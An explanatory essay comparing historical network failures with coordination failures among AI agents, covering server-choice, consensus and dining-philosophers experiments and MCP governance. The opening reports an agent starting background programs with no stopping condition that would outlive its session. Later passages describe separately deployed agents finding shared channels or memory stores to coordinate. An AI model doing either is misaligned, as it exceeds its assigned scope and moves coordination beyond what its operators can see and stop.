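Their first attempt failed. They asked an agent named Ash to check its files until nothing had changed, but Ash found one change, waited about three minutes and stopped. In the second attempt, each check changed the file that Ash was checking. Ash handed the job to two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the third, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, which mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

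The long exchange came on the fourth attempt, when a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, then gave them an opening question about how agents coordinate. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. They designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash.

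Two agents that must each answer every message with a question have no reason to stop, so the length of this exchange isn't emergent. The protocol is a better candidate for emergent behaviour because nobody had asked for one, but the opening question had already set the subject. The exchange also used few tokens, since 60,000 over nine days is fewer than 7,000 a day, or several pages of text. The background programs could have caused more trouble, because they would have kept running after the conversation ended.

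Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents meant to work separately found a shared channel and organised joint work.

A written record can pass a habit from one agent to the next only if the next agent reads it. In the AI Village, a public trial where several AI agents work side by side and share a group chat, agents kept records that their successors did not use. But on the wiki, later agents' wording followed what was already on the page.

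## What the network cases do and do not show about AI agents

The cases differ in how machines affected one another and in who could change the result.

| Case | Agents' rules | What coupled them | What was delayed or shared | Who could repair it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion collapse, 1986 | Fixed | Queues at shared links | Late acknowledgements | Authors of a few operating systems | Strong: a deliberate collapse and tests of the repair |
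| Routers in step | Fixed | Messages that delayed timers | Processing time | Makers of router software | Good: a model, simulations and one observed network |
| ARPANET's swinging routes | Fixed | Queues on links | Shared reports, ten seconds old | One operator | Strong: measurements before and after the repair |
| Conflicting route policies | Fixed until staff change them | Routes offered by neighbours | Nothing need be late | Several networks acting together | Proof, but little sign of lasting cases |
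| Flash crash, 2010 | Mostly fixed that day | Prices and trading volume | Volume of the previous minute | Exchanges and regulators | Full trade records, but the cause is disputed |
| Bidding bots on Ethereum | Adaptive | Places in a block | Public bids | Ethereum's developers and validators | Strong: nine months of recorded bids |
| Popular MCP servers | Adaptive | Other users' choices, perhaps | Download rankings | Marketplaces | Weak on the cause |
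| AI agents choosing servers | Adaptive, sensitive to wording | Limited capacity | An old status report and identical prompts | Whoever writes the prompts or assigns the jobs | Strong, but only for simulated servers |
| Conventions among AI agents | Adaptive | Results of past meetings | Records and lists of opinions | Whoever runs the group | Good, for simple invented tasks |
| Moltbook and the wiki | Adaptive, with human instructions | Posts and edits | Feeds and recent changes | Site operators and agents' owners | Large records, but uncertain causes |

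The strongest evidence comes from cases where someone changed one thing and measured what happened. For older networks, this evidence includes repairs to working systems, but for AI agents it comes almost entirely from experiments with invented tasks. None of the cases is a large failure that investigators have traced to interaction between AI agents, so any account of such failures has to rely on comparison with older networks.

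### When a comparison is sound

Darius and colleagues doubt that failures carry over easily from one field to another. They argue that risks depend on their domain, and that the collapse of a financial system has a structure that probably occurs nowhere else. This is too strict as a general rule, since the ARPANET's traffic and the AI agents in the server experiment swung back and forth for much the same reason. But it is a fair warning against comparing systems by their appearance. A comparison between an old network and a group of AI agents is sound if it passes three checks:

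- The older result follows from conditions that someone has written down.
- Measurements show that the AI agents meet those conditions.
- Taking away one of the conditions stops the behaviour among the AI agents too.

The agents' swinging between servers passes the test. They all read the same request counts and reacted alike, and they mostly stopped switching when the researchers hid the counts.

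Moltbook's agents wake at regular intervals, much as routers send routing messages, but that similarity isn't enough to show that the router model applies to them. Routers fall into step only if they can delay one another's timers. If the program sets each agent's wake-up times in advance, reading a hundred posts doesn't change them, and two agents that start ten minutes apart stay ten minutes apart. If the wait begins only when an agent has finished reading and replying, other agents' posts can delay its next wake-up, and the router model might apply.

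A comparison can also be useful for only some questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare MCP with the Internet's protocols because both connect unlike systems, both become more useful as more people adopt them, and both have a central body that approves the specification while outsiders write most of the software. Those similarities support conclusions about how slowly people adopt changes, but they are irrelevant to whether AI agents will overload a server.

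### Results that depend only on capacity, delay and response

A server that can handle 300 requests a second falls behind when 320 arrive each second, whoever sends them, so retries add up the same way for AI agents as for web browsers. If three layers each make four attempts, one request still becomes 64. To apply this arithmetic to agents, we only need to measure how many attempts they make.

The same holds for swings caused by old reports. Suppose a large group chooses between two equal servers, and a shared report shows that 70% chose server A last time, 20 percentage points more than half. The group reacts by moving away from A. If g is the strength of its reaction, then:

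```
next excess at A = −g × reported excess at A
```

| Report | Share choosing A, g = 0.8 | Share choosing A, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 34% | 20% |
| 2 | 63% | 95% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% |

The swings die out if g is below 1, but if it is above 1 they grow until everyone moves at once. This holds whether the choices come from a routing formula, a driver or a language model. The 1987 ARPANET revision worked by lowering g, because it limited how bad a busy link could look. In the consensus experiments, agents moved towards the majority instead of away from it, so a small lead grew if the majority force was above 1.

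Similar responses matter even without swings. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) points out that agents can safely share a random rule as long as each makes its own independent draw. Trouble starts when they reason alike about the same history, because their choices then become correlated. For N agents that each send a request with probability p, and whose choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is:

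```
variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]
```

Suppose 100 agents each send a request half the time to a server with room for 60 requests. If they choose independently, the total has a standard deviation of 5, and the server overflows about 2% of the time. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 16.5, and the server overflows about a quarter of the time, assuming the totals roughly follow a bell curve. Average demand is 50 in both cases, so an operator who watched only the average would notice no difference.

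These formulas assume that capacity stays the same whatever the agents do, which is true of a server but not of a fishery or a battery. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies four copies of a model that share an electricity reserve, each instructed to keep its own supply running. If they draw too much one night, less remains for later. Calculations for a shared server understate the harm from crowding on such a resource, because an overdrawn reserve can reduce service for many rounds, whereas a wasted place on a server loses one round of work.

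### Where AI agents differ from older machines

A router handles routing messages with fixed code, whereas an AI agent interprets what it reads, and a message can change how it makes later decisions. Results that assume fixed responses therefore apply less well to agents. For example, the proof that ordinary commercial contracts make routes settle assumes that each network keeps its ranking of routes. An agent that rereads a contract every day might rank the same two providers differently each time, as Qwen did when it chose routes in the test by Pereira and colleagues. But the three networks in BAD GADGET still have no stable arrangement, however well their agents understand one another's preferences.

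Agents' sensitivity to wording casts more doubt on numerical thresholds than on the mechanisms behind them. In the swinging example, g would differ between page layouts. Ezaki and colleagues tested which parts of the longer status report had led agents to try the recovered server. Adding separate observation times for the two servers to the short report alone raised the share of agents trying the recovered server by 92 percentage points with GPT-6 Luna and 71 with Claude Haiku 5.5. For Luna, this exceeded the 58-point increase from the full longer report in the main test. An engineer who measured the threshold with one report format would have to measure it again if the format changed.

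Identical wording doesn't guarantee identical results either. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) compared two separately written versions of one experiment. Both sent GPT-5.4 mini the same instructions through the same provider, with the same effort setting and length limit. In one condition, the paired agents succeeded together in 16 of 50 runs with one version and 3 of 29 with the other. A TCP timer, by contrast, always computes the same value from the same measurements.

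The older results about herding apply more strongly to agents that share a model. Independent programmers introduce small differences between their programs without trying, and those differences spread out demand. Agents that run on the same model and read the same prompt lack these differences. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a group can do worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is the best one for each member alone. The proof covers single decisions. When agents' choices also affect what they see next, as in a market, an early shared error can grow.

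Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that agents with the same training can reach different collective results, depending on how they start and whom they meet. The naming games support this, since groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on M in some runs and Q in others. But within each group, all the agents ended up choosing the same letter. Agents in one group can overload a server by acting alike, even if another group would have acted differently.

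Unlike a TCP sender, an AI agent can also read a warning about the problem. Whether this weakens the older result depends on how the agents respond. In the server experiment, missed deadlines fell sharply for both Luna and Haiku when the agents were given the explanation that server A could recover. The warning given to the drivers made the crowding worse, because nearly all the agents drew the same conclusion from it. An explanation can help agents find unused capacity, but if they all receive the same one, it doesn't determine which agent should go where.

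The last difference is that AI agents can choose to communicate through channels outside the network model. Results about a network apply only if agents communicate solely through the links in the model. For instance, a sealed-bid auction relies on bidders not seeing one another's bids. If the bidders are AI agents that can all write to one memory store, the auction may no longer be sealed. Older networks had hidden channels too, such as Autonet's dangling cable, but the cable could only reflect a signal, whereas an AI agent can recognise that a shared file would be useful and leave a message there.

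It is less clear how often agents do this without a prompt. The wiki's agents did, as did about 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, some agents' tasks required information that a partner could leave in a shared store. In one condition, only 2 of 100 agents running on GPT-6 Astra read such information in one version of the experiment, and 1 of 100 in the other. With GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 10 of 100 and 4 of 78. Usually the partner had never written anything. Designers should therefore expect that agents may use a shared store this way, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it every time.

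### Calls for a science of interaction

Several groups of researchers think these differences call for new theory. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM Research, argue that developers concentrate too much on what individual models can do. They propose measuring what they call functional agency, which has three parts:

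- The system chooses actions that serve an objective.
- It represents how its actions affect outcomes.
- It changes its behaviour when that relationship changes.

A thermostat meets only the first criterion. According to the 2025 assessment, a language model learns correlations between prompts and responses and adapts to its context, while a person can also imagine what would have happened otherwise and rethink a whole strategy. By these criteria, a TCP sender of 1988 is closer to the thermostat, because it reacts to delays and losses but has no representation of other senders.

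Miehling and colleagues also argue that a group of simple agents could have more agency than any of its members, for example by reasoning about causes when no single agent can. They cite research from psychology, biology and other fields, but no experiment on such a group. The network cases support their advice to study whole systems, because inspecting one router would not have revealed the swings. The cases don't support the claim about agency, because congestion collapse was a property of the whole network but the network was not pursuing a goal.

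Ferrarotti and colleagues offer a more practical programme, which borrows from a long debate in psychology about whether people act from character or because of their situation. For an AI agent, character corresponds to what the model learned in training, and the situation is its prompt, its record of events and the other agents. Learning agents in older research usually started with no knowledge, and their internal settings changed as they played. Language models start with habits from training and their settings normally stay fixed, so what they pick up from a group may disappear when they lose the record of it. So if a group keeps a bad convention only because each agent reads a list of past choices, clearing the list may be enough to end it.

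Ferrarotti and colleagues also want researchers to use causal methods that account for agents' effects on one another. Suppose a company warns half its driving agents about crowding and compares their journeys with those of the other half. If the warned agents change roads, they change the traffic for both halves, so the comparison misses part of the warning's effect. To measure the full effect, the company would have to vary the share of agents it warns from group to group and compare whole groups, as Ezaki and colleagues did with their groups of 20. Such tests are easier with AI agents than with people, because researchers can restart a run from the same moment and change one message.

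De Domenico (2026), in *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction*, similarly argues that understanding how agents interact will be as important as improving each one. Chopra (2026), in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, goes further, writing that coordination failures are fixed by better interaction rather than better reasoning. The road experiments fit only part of that claim, since reasoning shortened journeys for GPT-5.4 mini but didn't keep GPT-6 Luna from getting stuck.

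Darius and colleagues chose to classify what could go wrong. Their study names 17 risks in seven categories:

| Category | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Communication | Agents exchange too little information, or more than anyone can control |
| Start-up | An early mistake spreads and later decisions repeat it |
| Long-run behaviour | Different agents converge on the same harmful choice |
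| Exit | Agents lose trust in the others and leave |
| Coalitions | Sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement |
| Shared resources | Agents use up something that all of them need |
| Growing complexity | Safe components combine into an unsafe system |

The list is useful for a designer who might otherwise think only of overload. For example, firms leaving the market made the flash crash worse, which resembles an exit risk. But the crash also involved fast traders with similar habits and tightly linked markets, so it fits several categories, and classifying it this way doesn't show which cause mattered most. The study's risks come from existing literature and two imagined future systems, one for electricity and one for welfare payments. It doesn't estimate how likely they are, and it leaves prevention to later work.

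### The case for ordinary engineering

Others think the problems are familiar design faults that engineers should remove with familiar methods. In a critique discussed by Ferrarotti and colleagues, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of language-model systems ignore much of what researchers already know about multiple agents. This resembles the doubts Gomez and Rushby had about emergence in software, but La Malfa and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is for developers to return to structured protocols and formal methods.

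The best experimental support comes from Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*. They used the dining philosophers, a standard problem about deadlock that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described in 1965. Five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. An AI agent controlled each diner and could pick up a fork, put its forks down or wait. The researchers then changed the conditions for the model that deadlocked most often, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

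| Condition | Runs with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| Instructions that left out the goal | 100% |
| Standard instructions, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Neighbours told to start with different hands | 0% |
| Agents told to wait a turn or two at times | 0% |
| Ten diners instead of five | 10% |

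Under the rule about hands, even-numbered diners had to pick up the right-hand fork first and odd-numbered diners the left-hand fork. Programmers have used a version of this solution for decades, and one paragraph in the prompt was enough to apply it. With one round of messages, agents read one another's plans and then had to move, so an agent that changed its plan couldn't tell its neighbours first. With three rounds, agents could announce revised plans before moving. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's ability, determines whether the group deadlocks.

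That conclusion is a little stronger than the results support. Only Gemini was tested under all these changes, and zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The choice of model also mattered, since deadlock rates under the standard instructions ranged from 25% to 90% across the five models. The drop with ten diners also appeared when programs chose moves at random, so it may be due more to the number of diners than to AI.

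The count also records a deadlock whenever every fork is in use and nobody has two, even though an agent could put its fork down on the next turn. Groups running on Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 55% of runs, compared with 13% for random choosers. The Claude groups still ate about 50% more meals per turn, so the deadlock rate is a poor measure of lost work.

A known rule works well when the problem has a known solution, but many tasks for AI agents have none. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes an earlier analysis by Cemri and colleagues of seven popular frameworks for running several agents together. Across more than 200 tasks, the groups often did hardly better than a single agent. About 42% of failures came from poor specifications and 37% from agents working at cross purposes, while the rest came from faults in checking results or knowing when to stop.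 The 42% figure supports the engineers, but Cemri and colleagues also found that small changes to prompts or protocols weren't enough and that the systems needed deeper changes.

Another engineering method is to detect faulty agents and route work around them. *MeshHeal* (2026) proposes this for agents that still answer but have become less reliable. Other agents stop sending tasks to the degraded agent until it recovers. This suits a fault inside one agent, but there is no obvious agent to route around when every agent works correctly and the group still fails, as when all nine Haiku agents chose server A. Automatic removal can also make a failure worse, as Amazon found when its health checks kept taking working capacity out of service.

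The engineering view is right that a failure doesn't need a new kind of explanation just because it is emergent. Deadlock is emergent under the three-part test, and programmers routinely prevent it. The engineering view is weaker where it assumes that someone can test the system before people depend on it. A company that owns all its agents can run them together at full scale. On an open network, the agents belong to different owners, and a test with a few of them can miss what happens with many. Adding one router could tip the model network into synchronisation, and in the naming games a group's preferred word sometimes became certain only with thousands of agents. A model update can also change agents' responses after the test.

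### Who can deploy a repair

In 1988 the repair to TCP faced few obstacles. Jacobson and Karels changed software at the ends of connections, and a small number of people maintained the operating systems that contained it. The Internet also had only about 60,000 computers, judging by Bucknall and colleagues' report that the Morris worm, a self-copying program released that November, disabled over 6,000 of them, or about a tenth.

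The owner of each machine also had a reason to install the repair, because in Jacobson's test even a single connection ran faster with slow start. Many security measures, by contrast, give a user little benefit until others adopt them too.

For AI agents, the answer depends on where the fault is:

| Repair | Who can decide on it | Who has to act for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Limit requests to one service | The service's owner | Nobody else |
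| Change how a hosted model responds | The company that runs the model | Nobody else, unless users have stayed on an older version |
| Cap retries in a toolkit for building agents | The toolkit's developers | Everyone who has built an agent with an older version |
| Change the MCP specification | MCP's maintainers | Authors of AI applications and of tens of thousands of servers |
| Resolve conflicting goals | The agents' owners | At least one owner, who has to give something up |

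Some repairs are now easier than in 1988. Moltbook's operators halved the number of daily posts by editing one checklist. A company can update a hosted model for millions of users without asking them to install anything. But an update that fixes one shared habit may introduce another, and every agent using the model will acquire it at about the same time. TCP's repair, by contrast, spread from machine to machine, so old and new versions ran side by side and engineers could compare them.

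Changes that both ends of an exchange must support are harder to make. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of web page encryption. The necessary standards existed by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still sent pages unencrypted by default. Certificates cost money and were difficult to set up. Encryption became widespread after a service called Let's Encrypt made certificates simpler and cheaper, browsers began warning visitors about unencrypted pages, and the American government required encryption on its own sites. IPv6, standardised in 1998, reaches about half of Internet users nearly three decades later.

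MCP has begun to accumulate old features in the same way. Its March 2025 specification added a method for AI applications to register automatically with servers that require a login. A study cited by Bucknall and colleagues found flaws in 96.6% of the tested servers that used this method. The November 2025 specification moved to a different method but kept the first as a fallback because existing software relied on it.

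A dispute in April 2026 shows how a repair can stall earlier, when deciding whether to make it. The security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official toolkits start a local server by passing a command to the computer's operating system without checking it. Anyone who can alter an application's settings can therefore make it run a harmful program. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but every existing local server would have stopped working until its author supplied the necessary file. Anthropic replied that MCP treats those settings as trusted and that the application's developer is responsible for protecting them.

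Bucknall and colleagues conclude that security will become harder to add as MCP grows, but they don't claim to have measured an existing shortfall in security. They also note limits to the comparison with the Internet. Public research money paid for the development of the Internet's protocols over decades, while companies developed those for AI agents in months. People's weakness for scams changes little over time, but a new model can be easier or harder to fool than the last, so model updates may solve some problems that the protocol can't.

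Their argument about adoption also applies to overload. An idempotency key prevents a duplicate order only if the agent sends the key and the server recognises it. A limit on retries doesn't require the agent and server to cooperate, so it is the better first step.

Their other concern is who makes the decisions. MCP has two lead maintainers, appointed for life, and only they can propose changes to how the project is governed. Six core maintainers share authority over its technical direction. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts MCP and, since August 2026, A2A. It allows at most eight top-tier members, each of which appoints one person to the governing board. The next tier shares a single seat, and lower tiers have none. During the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the foundation's charter.

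At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TCP and IP, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints most of the leaders, and participants have a formal way to remove them. The organisation is less open in practice than these rules suggest. Companies pay many of the people who take part, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019.

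Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated control might make repairs faster, because a few people could prioritize safety. But just as many people would still have to install the repairs. Concentrated control also leaves outsiders with little recourse when the maintainers decide that a problem is someone else's responsibility. Outsiders could start a rival protocol, but most of the companies that might support one already back MCP.

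A more drastic option is to build new infrastructure for agents. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) compares upgrading the web's systems, replacing them, and combining the two approaches. It notes that a change to an Internet address can take up to a day to reach some users, because providers keep old copies, and proposes an index of agents that updates in under a second. Its case depends on a forecast of trillions of agents that move and change constantly. It also points out that even encryption, which engineers could add on top of the existing web, needed new browsers, new servers and a worldwide system for issuing certificates.

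A faster index would eliminate outdated reports, one of the two causes of the ARPANET's swings. The other cause would remain if thousands of agents read the same up-to-date entry at the same moment and responded in the same way.
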